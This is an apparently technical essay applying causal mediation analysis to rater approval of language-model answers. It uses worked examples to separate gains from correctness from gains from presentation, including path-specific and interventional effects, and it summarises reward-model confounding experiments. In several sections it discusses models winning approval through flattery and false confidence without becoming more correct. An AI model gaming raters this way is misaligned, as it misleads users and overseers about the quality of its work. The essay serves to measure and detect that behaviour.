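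Another condition produced the opposite error. Some participants received arguments both for and against each answer. They judged 57.3% of the answers to be correct, the same as with no explanation, so the gap was zero. But they accepted more of the correct answers (67.7%) and fewer of the wrong ones (about 47%), so the explanations had made them better judges. Each condition had only 25 participants judging eight answers each, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Even if they are, it is arithmetically possible for raters to improve with or without a gap appearing.

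Reporting approval separately for right and wrong answers avoids both errors. It requires no extra data, since anyone who can compute the gap already knows which answers were correct. However, it does not explain why raters approved the wrong ones.

### Correct by whose standard?

Every version of this measure needs a standard of correctness that does not depend on the raters. Programs can be checked with tests, and a shopping trip can be judged by its outcome once that is known. The standard may be coarser than the raters' judgement. A program that fails one of 34 official tests counts as wrong, just like a program that fails all of them, so a rater who approves the nearly perfect one adds to the gap.

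In the reading task, the standard was the judgement of several people with unlimited time, so the gap measured how far one hurried reader departed from them. This is reasonable when the answer is in the text and a patient reader can find it. It works less well for a business plan or a letter of condolence, because a panel with more time would still be judging by taste and might share the raters' weaknesses. If the panel enjoys flattery as much as the raters do, a more flattering model will raise both groups' ratings equally and the gap will stay at zero.

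## Direct and indirect effects of a new model on approval

In the running example, treating the 12-point gap as the suspicious part of the approval gain amounts to assuming that better answers earned the other ten points. To check that, the developer needs to know how often raters approve each model's right and wrong answers. Suppose the figures are these:

| | Share of answers that are right | Approval of right answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval |
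|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| New model | 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% |

The new model is correct more often, and raters are more likely to approve both its correct and its incorrect answers. For simplicity, we assume that task quality depends only on correctness, so any other difference between the models is a difference in presentation.

Mediation analysis treats correctness as a mediator. The *indirect effect* is the part of the model's effect on approval that passes through correctness, and the *direct effect* is the part that does not. The new presentation still affects approval through the text and the rater's beliefs, as in the four-node graph, and its effect counts as direct only because it does not pass through correctness.

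Epidemiologists had long discussed such effects informally. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, Robins was the first to define them mathematically for exposures that change over time, in 1986. The definitions below go back to Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and to Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*.

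### Four effects

Let M(old) be 1 if the old model would answer a given question correctly and 0 if not, and define M(new) the same way for the new model. Let Y(new, m) be the rater's verdict on an answer with the new model's presentation and correctness m (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and define Y(old, m) the same way for the old model's presentation.

The *total effect* is the ordinary effect of replacing the model, with presentation and correctness both free to change:

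TE = E[Y(new, M(new)) − Y(old, M(old))].

The *controlled direct effect* changes the presentation while holding correctness at one value for every question:

CDE(m) = E[Y(new, m) − Y(old, m)].

The controlled direct effect can take a different value for each m. In the example, it is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 for right answers and 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 for wrong ones. There is no controlled indirect effect because, as Pearl points out, holding a variable constant cannot switch off the direct path.

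The *natural direct effect* also changes only the presentation, but it leaves each answer as right or wrong as the old model would have made it:

NDE = E[Y(new, M(old)) − Y(old, M(old))].

The *natural indirect effect* keeps the old presentation and changes each answer's correctness to what the new model would have achieved:

NIE = E[Y(old, M(new)) − Y(old, M(old))].

Both natural effects involve an answer that neither model wrote. For example, Y(new, M(old)) is the verdict on an answer that reads like the new model's but is right only where the old model's would have been.

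Pearl uses a medical example to show how natural and controlled direct effects can differ. A patient takes aspirin only if he receives a certain treatment, and the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds his aspirin intake at its level without treatment, which is none, and the treatment then does nothing. If he takes a fixed dose of aspirin whether or not he is treated, the treatment works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

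### The mediation formula

Pearl showed that the natural effects can sometimes be computed from ordinary averages. In the simplest case, nothing else influences any two of the three variables (model, correctness and approval). The *mediation formula* is then

NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | new, m) − E(Y | old, m)] × P(m | old)

NIE = Σₘ E(Y | old, m) × [P(m | new) − P(m | old)].

Here E(Y | new, m) is the approval rate among the new model's answers with correctness m, P(m | old) is the share of the old model's answers with that correctness, and Σₘ means adding up the results for right and wrong answers. The first line is an average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the old model was right and wrong. The second applies the old approval rates to the change in correctness. With the figures from the table,

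NDE = (0.90 − 0.80) × 0.50 + (0.70 − 0.40) × 0.50 = 0.20

NIE = 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.50) + 0.40 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.04.

Under the old presentation, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 40% to 80%. Ten more right answers in every hundred therefore bring only four more approvals, so better answers account for a rise in approval of four percentage points rather than ten.

### Two values for the same improvement

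The direct and indirect effects add up to 24 points, but approval rose by only 22. The difference comes from the order in which the two changes are made. The next table gives the approval rate for every combination of presentation and accuracy, including the two that no model produced.

| | Old accuracy (50% right) | New accuracy (60% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Old presentation | 60% | 64% |
| New presentation | 80% | 82% |

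The rise in approval from 60% to 82% can be split in two ways. If accuracy improves first, the ten extra right answers add four points and the new presentation then adds 18. If the presentation changes first, it adds 20 points and the ten extra right answers then add only two. Statisticians often call the four points the *pure* indirect effect and the two points the *total* indirect effect. The total indirect effect and the natural direct effect of 20 points add up to the full 22.

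The extra right answers raise approval less under the new presentation because raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They now approve right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, down from 40 under the old presentation. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of correctness on approval depends on the presentation.

Some narrowing was likely, since raters already approved 80% of right answers and had little room to approve more. That doesn't explain all of it, because the odds of approval were six times as high for a right answer as for a wrong one under the old presentation and are only about four times as high under the new one. Approval is also weaker evidence that an answer is right. If half of all answers are right, the chance that an approved answer is right falls from 67% under the old presentation to 56% under the new one.

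With the new presentation, making an answer right adds only 20 percentage points to its chance of approval, so training on approval rewards accuracy less. A layout that helped raters notice mistakes could have the opposite effect. If they approved 90% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones, making an answer right would add 60 points.

A regression can represent the interaction with one extra term. In the example, the chance of approval is

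0.40 + 0.30 × new + 0.40 × right − 0.20 × new × right,

where "new" is 1 for the new model and "right" is 1 for a right answer. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, gives formulas for computing the effects from such coefficients. They yield a direct effect of 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.20 and an indirect effect of 0.10 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.02. The direct effect has two versions as well. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) defines it relative to either treatment, and using the new model's accuracy instead of the old one's gives 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.18.

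Many researchers leave out the interaction between treatment and mediator. The traditional method multiplies the regression coefficient for the treatment's effect on the mediator by the coefficient for the mediator's effect on the outcome. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, list the conditions under which this product equals a causal indirect effect, including that treatment and mediator do not interact. They also report that fewer than 4% of the mediation analyses they reviewed in leading psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 used the causal approach.

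In the running example, the traditional method would assign a single value to a right answer, although the true value is 0.40 for the old model and 0.20 for the new one. With equal numbers of answers from each model, the regression estimates this value at about 0.30 and attributes 3.0 points to better answers. With nine old answers for every new one, it would attribute 3.8 points, even though the models and raters were the same.

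### Choosing the effect that fits the question

Nguyen and colleagues recommend choosing an effect by what the researcher wants to learn. Some researchers want to explain a total effect that has already occurred, while others want to predict what an intervention would do. In the example, each quantity corresponds to a different question:

| Question | Quantity | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How much did approval rise when the new model replaced the old one? | Total effect | 22 |
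| How much would the new presentation add if every answer were right? | Controlled direct effect, right answers | 10 |
| How much would it add if every answer were wrong? | Controlled direct effect, wrong answers | 30 |
| How much would the old model gain from the new presentation alone? | Natural direct effect | 20 |
| How much would the old model gain from the new model's accuracy alone? | Natural indirect effect | 4 |
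| How much would the new model lose if it fell back to the old accuracy? | Total indirect effect | 2 |

A controlled effect is useful for evaluating a policy that fixes a variable. For example, a company that could guarantee right answers would care about the ten-point effect. Someone worried about mistakes that users fail to notice would look at the 30-point effect.

Natural effects are suited to evaluating a policy that blocks one path and leaves the others unchanged. Pearl's example is sex discrimination in hiring, where an applicant's sex may influence the employer directly or through qualifications. Hiding applicants' sex from employers would leave only the indirect effect, so a policymaker could use that effect to predict how much disparity would remain. Similarly, a developer could restore the old presentation and keep the gain in accuracy, which would raise approval by four points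 over the old model.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect need not give the effect of better answers. In the example, the remainder is either 12 points or minus 8, depending on which controlled effect the developer subtracts. The 12 points are how much the new model's advantage would shrink, from 22 points to ten, if every answer from both models were right. But most of that reduction comes from removing wrong answers, on which the new presentation has its largest effect. Robins and Greenland distinguished the two quantities because the share of a disease that doctors could prevent by controlling an intermediate cause need not equal the share that passes through it.

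### Shares of the gain

Researchers often divide the indirect effect by the total effect and call the result the *proportion mediated*. In the example, it is 18% (4 out of 22) if the developer measures the effect of the extra right answers under the old presentation, and 9% (2 out of 22) if the developer measures it under the new one.

Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, distinguishes the two figures. The first is the share of the effect that mediation *explains*, which the change in the mediator could have achieved alone. The second is the share *owed* to mediation, which would have been lost if the mediator had not responded. In his invented example, a training programme raises students' exam pass rate by 46 points, partly by getting more of them to do homework. The extra homework alone explains 7% of the gain, but 30% is owed to it, because homework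 helps much more when students are also in the programme.

The interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act on a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug is effective.

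In the running example, the choice between 9% and 18% makes little practical difference, because presentation produced most of the gain either way. In Pearl's training programme, the same choice could determine whether a school concentrates on homework. A developer can avoid the choice by reporting 20 points for presentation alone, four for accuracy alone and minus two for the interaction.

Shares are more misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. A standard example is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly. It also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely, so its indirect effect is protective. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, as before, but writes so curtly that raters approve only 77% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. Better accuracy adds four points to approval and the curt style removes three, so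 approval rises by one point and the proportion mediated is 400%. If raters liked the style slightly less and approved 75% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, approval would fall by one point and the proportion would be minus 400%, even though accuracy would still add four points.

*Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (2023) treats the proportion mediated as meaningful when all the effects share a sign. Teaching slides from Queen's University (2024) warn against using it alone as evidence for or against mediation.

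The same problem arises when a new model is less accurate but its presentation appeals more to raters. If the new model had the presentation from the running example but was right only 40% of the time, approval would still rise by 18 points, to 78%. The proportion mediated would be minus 22%, which few readers could interpret. It would be much clearer to say that presentation alone raised approval by 20 points and lower accuracy alone reduced it by four.

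### "Direct" does not mean "manipulative"

The 20-point direct effect includes everything about the new model that raised approval without making more answers right. Flattery and false confidence would count towards it, but so would a clearer layout or a friendly tone the user had requested. With real answers, it would also include approvals earned by improvements that the measure of correctness missed, such as when a program still failed but came closer to working.

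The 30-point effect on wrong answers is more suspicious than the ten-point effect on right ones, because the wrong answers did not do the job. But the 30 points are a net figure. A clear layout might have helped raters catch mistakes and cut their approval of wrong answers by ten points, while a confident tone raised it by 40. Likewise, a direct effect of zero could result from a helpful change and a manipulative one cancelling out.

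Whether the direct or the indirect effect looks suspect also depends on which mediator the analyst chooses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses answer length, so its direct effect is meant to capture quality and its indirect effect is the part to remove. If the developer in the running example had measured flattery instead of correctness, better answers would have been part of the direct effect.

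## Path-specific effects and when they can be identified

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that an analysis with one mediator can only separate the paths through that mediator from all other paths. A developer who considers correctness and clarity legitimate can choose flattery as the mediator, so that the direct effect includes both. This works only if none of the three features affects another.

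A *path-specific effect* is the part of an effect that travels along a chosen set of routes through a causal graph. Suppose the graph for the running example is

choice of model → correctness, clarity and flattery → rater's belief → approval.

The choice of model affects all three features of the answer, and each feature affects what the rater believes about the answer. The features do not yet affect one another.

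### Choosing which arrows carry the change

Holding a variable constant cannot isolate a path that runs through it, because the variable has to change for the path to work. The rater's belief, for example, has to respond to better answers but not to extra flattery. Pearl therefore switches off arrows instead of fixing variables. His definition amounts to three steps:

1. Mark the arrows on the routes that count.
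2. Replace the old model with the new one. Each marked arrow passes on the current value of the variable it starts from. Every other arrow passes on the value that this variable would have had under the old model.
3. Subtract the old model's approval rate from the approval rate that results.

To measure the legitimate paths, the developer marks every arrow except those into and out of flattery. The rater then forms a belief about an answer that is as correct and as clear as the new model's but flatters her only as much as the old model's would have. Let Y(m, c, f) be her verdict on an answer with correctness m, clarity c and flattery f, and let M, C and F be the values that each model would produce. The effect is

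E[Y(M(new), C(new), F(old))] − E[Y(M(old), C(old), F(old))].

In the running example, raters approved 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones under the old presentation, and 90% and 70% under the new one. Suppose the new presentation consists of a clearer layout and more flattery. The developer shows raters some answers with the clearer layout and no extra flattery, and they approve 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. With 60% of answers right, approval would be

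0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.66.

The legitimate paths therefore account for six of the 22 points. Flattery adds the other 16 by raising approval of wrong answers from 30% to 70%. As with two paths, the split depends on the order in which the changes are made.

The developer should not measure each feature alone and add up the results, because the sum would miss part of the six-point gain. Better accuracy alone adds four points. The clearer layout alone adds none, because at the old accuracy the extra approvals of right answers cancel the lost approvals of wrong ones. Together they add six, because raters' approval depends more on accuracy when the layout exposes mistakes.

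### The recanting witness

In 2001, Pearl noticed that some path-specific effects cannot be computed even when no hidden factor influences two variables in the graph, but he left open which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl answered that question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005).

In one example, AZT, a drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia and severe headaches, which patients treat with antibiotics and painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the use of antibiotics. Researchers might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. No experiment can reveal this effect, because pneumonia would have to be at its level with AZT when it affects survival directly, and at its level without AZT when it determines the use of antibiotics. An experiment can answer the same question about painkillers,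 because headaches affect survival only through the use of painkillers.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a *recanting witness*, because it behaves like a witness who changes her story. A variable other than the treatment is a recanting witness if

- a path that counts leads from the treatment to it,
- a path that counts leads from it to the outcome, and
- a path that does not count also leads from it to the outcome.

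If the graph contains such a variable, the effect is not identifiable without further assumptions, even if researchers could run every possible experiment on the graph's variables. If it contains none, experiments can identify the effect, provided that no hidden factor influences two of the variables. This result also relies on *cross-world independence*, an assumption about outcomes that nobody can observe together.

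In both the original criterion and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), the presence of a witness prevents identification. Farquhar and colleagues, who use path-specific effects as training objectives, restate the criterion with what appears to be a stray "no", which makes the absence of a witness the obstacle.

In the graph above, the rater's belief is not a recanting witness, even though both legitimate and manipulative influences pass through it. The legitimate and manipulative paths separate before they reach her belief, and belief has only one arrow to approval, which the effect includes. The rater therefore forms a single belief from an answer that combines the new model's correctness and clarity with the old model's flattery, and she acts on that belief.

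Belief would become a recanting witness if it had two paths to approval and the developer counted only one. For example, a rater who thinks an answer is right may approve it for that reason, but may also come to like the model and approve partly out of goodwill. To exclude the goodwill, the developer would need her to hold one belief when she judged the answer and another when she formed her opinion of the model.

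Avin and colleagues also proved that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that switches off only arrows leaving the treatment. The developer can therefore check whether cutting arrows that leave "choice of model" is enough to remove every unwanted path and nothing else. Here it is, because cutting the arrow to flattery removes only the path through flattery.

### When correctness raises confidence

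The check can fail when the features of an answer affect one another. Models may sound more confident when they are right, perhaps because a correct solution leaves less to hedge about. The graph then needs a fourth feature, expressed confidence, with arrows into it from the choice of model and from correctness, and an arrow out to the rater's belief. Correctness now has two paths to approval, since the rater may see that the answer is right or may trust it because it sounds confident.

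A developer who accepts any cue that tracks quality as a good reason for approval would count the second route as legitimate, because this confidence comes from being right. A stricter developer may want approval to reflect only what raters can verify in the answer, and would exclude the route.

Let T(model, m) be the confidence with which a model expresses an answer of correctness m, and let Y(m, t) be the rater's verdict on an answer with correctness m and confidence t, with everything else as in the old model. The two developers want to know the approval rates for different answers:

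- Including the confidence that correctness causes: E[Y(M(new), T(old, M(new)))].
- Excluding it: E[Y(M(new), T(old, M(old)))].

In the inclusive version, each answer has the new model's correctness and the confidence with which the old model would have expressed an answer of that correctness. This excludes any confidence the new model adds regardless of whether the answer is correct. The inclusive version is identifiable under the conditions above because it cuts only the arrow from the choice of model to confidence. In the strict version, correctness is a recanting witness because it takes its new value when the rater examines the answer but its old value when it determines how confidently the answer is expressed.

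For example, suppose the new model keeps the old model's presentation and only its accuracy improves, from 50% to 60%. Both models sound confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. Approval rises from 60% to 64%, and the inclusive developer attributes all four points to correctness.

The strict developer needs to know how raters would react to answers with the new model's correctness and the old model's confidence. Suppose an experiment with altered answers shows that raters approve half of the answers that are right but sound unsure, and half of those that are wrong but sound confident. The developer still needs to know how often both models are right about the same question. That overlap could be anywhere from 10 to 50 questions in every hundred.

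| Who is right about the question | Questions per hundred, highest overlap | Questions per hundred, lowest overlap | The mixed answer | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 50 | 10 | right, confident | 80% |
| Only the new model | 10 | 50 | right, unsure | 50% |
| Only the old model | 0 | 40 | wrong, confident | 50% |
| Neither | 40 | 0 | wrong, unsure | 40% |
| **Approval of all mixed answers** | **61%** | **53%** | | |

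Apart from the confidence it causes, correctness therefore adds one point in one case and removes seven in the other. An experiment that sends each question to only one model would produce the same results in both cases. Avin and colleagues based their proof on the same kind of ambiguity. They constructed two artificial systems that give the same results in every experiment, although the treatment switches a variable from 0 to 1 in a third of cases in one system and never in the other.

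The overlap matters here only because correctness and confidence interact. If raters approved 60% of both kinds of mismatched answer instead of 50%, confidence would add 20 points whether the answer was right or wrong, and the strict effect would be two points at any overlap. Avin and colleagues mention that researchers can identify an effect in linear models despite a recanting witness. But a developer would have to show that the effects were additive, and in the running example they were not.

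With language models, the developer can also try both treatments on the same case, which is rarely possible with patients. The developer can put every question to both the old and new models and count how often both are right. If both were right on 45 of every 100 questions, the mixed answers would earn 60% approval, and the strict effect would be zero. This works well if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. If a model's answers vary between attempts, the developer has to decide which of the old model's attempts to pair with which of the new model's.

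No such remedy exists when the witness is a mental state of the rater, as in the goodwill example. Once a rater has read the new model's answer, nobody can find out what she would have believed if she had read only the old model's answer.

A judgement about legitimacy can therefore determine whether a developer can estimate the legitimate share. When each question is sent to one model, the inclusive developer gets an estimate of four points, while the strict developer gets only a range from minus seven to one. That is a practical reason to prefer the inclusive definition, but it does not make the path that the strict definition excludes legitimate.

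### Splitting the model into components

One way around the obstacle is to divide the treatment into parts. James Robins and Thomas Richardson illustrated this with cigarettes. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other substances in smoke cause them only in other ways. A nicotine-free cigarette would then remove the path through blood pressure, and researchers could measure the result in an ordinary trial. Effects defined this way are called *separable effects*.

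Mats Stensrud and colleagues developed the idea for cases in which one event rules out another. A drug for prostate cancer may appear to prevent cancer deaths partly because it causes fatal heart disease, since patients who die of heart disease cannot later die of cancer. Stensrud and colleagues ask what effect a modified drug would have if it kept the component that acts on the cancer but lacked the one that acts on the heart.

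Developers may find this easier than drug makers do, because they decide what goes into training. In the running example, they could try to build a hybrid model with the new model's accuracy and layout and the old model's level of flattery. If they succeeded, raters would approve 66% of its answers, and they could observe this figure directly instead of calculating it from imaginary combinations. OpenAI could have trained its April 2025 update with and without the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and compared how people responded to each version.

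Such a comparison would show the effect of the training signal, which may differ from the effect of flattery because the signal could also have changed the answers' length, layout or even accuracy. To interpret the result as the effect of a path, the developer has to assume that each component affects approval only through its own path. The components may not be separable if the same training examples teach a model both to explain its work well and to flatter.

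Separable effects also don't answer the strict developer's question. A hybrid with the new accuracy and the old tone would still sound surer when it was right, so it would produce the inclusive effect. Removing that link would require a further component that controls how the model's tone responds to being right. Making the model always sound equally confident would remove the link, but it would also change how the model presents answers that both models get right. The developer would then learn the effect of a new style, not how much of the original gain came through each path.

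### Drawing mediators at random

Another approach, *interventional effects*, sets a mediator to a random draw from the values it takes under one model or the other, usually among cases with similar characteristics measured beforehand. The developer then needs to know only how often each model's answers sound confident, not how confident the old model would have sounded on a particular question.

*Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2017) extended the method to several mediators. Analysts don't need to know which mediator affects which, and the method works even if the mediators share a hidden cause. They still have to measure anything that influences both a mediator and the outcome. *Interventional Approach for Path-Specific Effects* (Lin and VanderWeele, 2017) proposed a similar substitute for path-specific effects that are hard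 to identify.

In the example with correctness and confidence, the old model's answers are right half the time and sound confident half the time. If the developer assigned confidence at random, it would no longer mark the right answers, and approval would fall from 60% to 55%. The calculation then changes one distribution at a time:

| Share of answers that are right | Share that sound confident | Approval with random pairing |
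|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55.0% |
| 60% | 50% | 57.0% |
| 60% | 60% | 59.2% |

The interventional effect through correctness is 2.0 points, and the effect through confidence is 2.2. They add up to 4.2 points, but approval rose by 4.0. Vansteelandt and Daniel account for such differences with a remainder. Here it is −0.2 points and reflects a change in how the mediators occur together. Matching confidence to correctness added 5.0 points to the old model's approval and adds 4.8 to the new model's.

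The strict developer now has an estimate, but it is of the interventional effect, not the path-specific effect. The interventional effect is two points, while the path-specific effect could not exceed one point at any possible overlap. The interventional effect applies to a hypothetical setting where how confident each answer sounds is assigned at random. It could help predict the results of a policy that changes how often models sound confident, but it does not show how the new model gained approval.

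Miles (2022) raises a more serious objection in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*. He argues that a measure of mediation should be zero whenever the treatment affects no individual's outcome through the mediator. The natural indirect effect meets this standard, but he proves that the interventional indirect effect may not.

Suppose half of all questions are easy for raters to check and half are impossible to check. Both models answer the same half of the easy questions correctly, and raters approve exactly those answers. The old model gets every impossible question wrong and the new model gets every one right, but raters cannot tell and approve as many answers as before, so the better accuracy produces no extra approvals. Overall accuracy still rises from 25% to 75%. If the developer draws correctness at random from these overall rates, approval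 of the easy questions rises from 25% to 75%, and the interventional effect is 25 points. The false effect in Miles's own counterexample can come arbitrarily close to 25 points.

In this case, the developer could solve the problem by recording which questions are easy to check and drawing separately within each group. Miles's counterexample is harder to repair because the treatment affects the variable that separates the groups. Whether a rater checks an answer could be such a variable, since a confident tone may discourage her from checking. Drawing within groups defined by that variable does not make the interventional effect meet the standard he proposed. The effect can also have the wrong sign, even when every individual's mediated effect has the same sign or is zero.

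Vansteelandt and Daniel had described a similar case themselves. Exposure to tobacco smoke before birth raises the risk of asthma and wheezing only in children with a particular genotype. If a programme reduced smoking only among mothers whose children lacked that genotype, it would have no effect through smoking, but the interventional effect would not be zero. They therefore insist on taking the remainder into account when judging how much of an effect a path explains.

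Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that a false effect of this kind would arise only in extremely unusual settings, because the people whose mediator changes would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome depends on the mediator. Miles replied that ruling this out requires a further assumption, one version of which still allows an effect with the wrong sign. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts his objection and proposes replacement effects, based on what it calls information transfer, that avoid the problem.

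A complete separation is probably rare among raters too, but a partial one is easy to imagine. A better model may gain most of its accuracy on hard questions, which raters are least able to check. An interventional effect that ignored difficulty would then count approvals that raters gave for other reasons as effects of correctness, making the new model's gain look more legitimate than it was.

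## The assumptions an estimate needs

Under the mediation formula, four points of the approval gain in the running example came from better accuracy alone and 20 from presentation alone. Those figures are right only if several assumptions hold, and assigning the model at random guarantees only one of them. As before, A is the model that answers a question and a stands for either model. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

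### One answer, many ways to edit it

*Consistency* requires that the rater's verdict is Y(a, m) whenever model a gives an answer of correctness m, regardless of how the answer came to have that correctness. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) points out that the assumption fails if people react differently to a mediator's value when researchers impose it than when it arises naturally.

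Natural effects involve answers that neither model wrote, so the developer has to specify what those answers would look like. "The same answer, less flattering" could mean deleting the compliments, replacing them with neutral sentences of the same length, or rewriting the whole answer in a cooler tone. If raters approve 66% of the answers with the compliments deleted and 58% of those rewritten in a cooler tone, flattery has no single effect. Correctness is even harder to edit, because a wrong program may contain one mistyped character or solve the wrong problem, and raters will probably treat these errors differently.

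Medical researchers face the same problem. In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) reanalyse a trial in which infants either ate or avoided peanuts, and ask how much of the protection against allergy came through a change in the immune system. They concede that the question may not be well defined, because an immune marker could be set to a given value in several ways.

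A developer can at least test whether the choice of edit matters by having several editors revise the same answers independently and different raters judge each version. If approval differs between versions, the developer can report the effect of a specific edit, such as deleting compliments, but not the effect of "flattery" in general. If the editor is a language model, an instruction to flatter less may also fail on some answers. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* handles such imperfect manipulations with *encouragement designs*, which randomise a nudge instead of the value of the mediator (here, the amount of flattery). These designs support conclusions about only a subset of cases.

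### What random assignment secures

The next assumption is that nothing influences both the choice of model and approval, or both the choice of model and correctness. Formally, {Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A for every combination of models and correctness. Random assignment makes this true among all assigned users, but it may not hold among those who leave a rating, because users choose whether to rate. If one model's curt replies drive annoyed users away before they rate it, the two models will be rated by different kinds of people. Asking a random sample of assigned users for a rating, and following up with those who don't reply, reduces the problem.

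Under this assumption, the developer knows that the new model raised approval by 22 points and correctness by 10. The experiment does not show how correctness affected approval, because nobody assigned correctness at random.

Imai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which researchers randomly showed students one of two versions of a television news story about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the second version made students less tolerant of the Klan by making public order seem more important to them. They randomised the story but not the students' attitudes. Conservative students may have cared more about public order and, in some cases, also had more sympathy for the Klan, so political ideology could distort the apparent effect of concern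 for public order on tolerance.

### Users who write the prompts they rate

An estimate therefore also needs correctness to be unrelated, within each model's answers, to how raters would judge a right or a wrong answer:

Y(a, m) ⊥ M(a) given A = a.

This assumption often fails when users rate answers to their own questions. If experts ask harder questions and also judge more strictly, lenient raters see a higher share of correct answers, and correctness appears to raise approval more than it does.

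If random assignment of prompts to raters isn't possible, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that developers record what they know about each user, or ask users to explain their choices, and compare people with similar aims. Random assignment breaks the link between a rater's expertise and the question, but a question's difficulty can still influence both correctness and approval. For example, the model is more likely to get a difficult proof wrong, and any rater is less able to check it.

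The developer could remove that link too by editing answers, so that some raters see a right version of an answer and others a wrong one. Miles observes that an experiment which randomises both treatment and mediator no longer shows how the treatment affects the mediator, and an indirect effect depends on that relationship. With language models, the developer can easily recover it by running both models separately and counting their right answers, without raters.

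Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much confounding harms a reward model. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, usually on different kinds of prompt. Another group had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how helpful an answer to a harmful request was. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the rater's aim matched the type of prompt in between 50% (no association) and 100% of cases.

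They gave each reward model the rater's aim and then tested it on new comparisons. The table compares a standard design with an *adversarial* one, which learns to discard information in the text that only predicts the rater's aim.

| Training cases where aim matched prompt | Standard, matched test cases | Standard, mismatched test cases | Adversarial, mismatched test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
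| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The standard model's accuracy on matched cases improved as the association grew stronger, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen no problem. The adversarial design recovered much of the lost accuracy while some mismatched cases remained in training. When none remained, it did slightly worse than the standard model, and both were close to guessing. Even a perfect record of the confounder, which a company collecting clicks could not have, did not make up for the missing mismatched cases.

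### Combinations that never occur

*Positivity* is the assumption that those combinations exist. For natural effects, both right and wrong answers must have some chance of occurring under each model for every relevant kind of question x:

0 < P(M(a) = m | A = a, X = x).

Miles complains that researchers have given this condition far less attention than its counterpart for total effects. It fails if the old model never solves a hard problem, because evaluators then have no right answers to hard problems to judge in the old presentation. The mediation formula uses those verdicts to calculate the value of the new model's successes. Without them, a regression will still produce a number by extrapolating from easier problems.

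Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, since nearly every answer is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace texts with their features. Their *latent sufficiency* assumption is that a set of features captures everything about the prompt and answers that affects how people value them. *Latent positivity* then requires every combination of those features to have some chance of occurring. If both hold, along with consistency and no confounding, ratings of old texts can predict ratings of a new text with the same features. This approach requires finding all the features that matter, because leaving one out biases the estimated effects of the others.

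A second experiment measured the harm from features that nearly always occur together. It used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. The researchers computed each preference from these scores instead of asking people, weighting truthfulness one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They hid the scores from the reward model and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. They then tested the model on comparisons where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

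| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy when the features conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The whole UltraFeedback dataset has a correlation of 0.63, so the third row is close to real conditions. The decline occurs because only conflicting comparisons show how the rater trades one feature against the other. If differences in the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of comparisons in which they conflict is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. That is 50% at a correlation of zero, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. More data could compensate here because some conflicts always remained.

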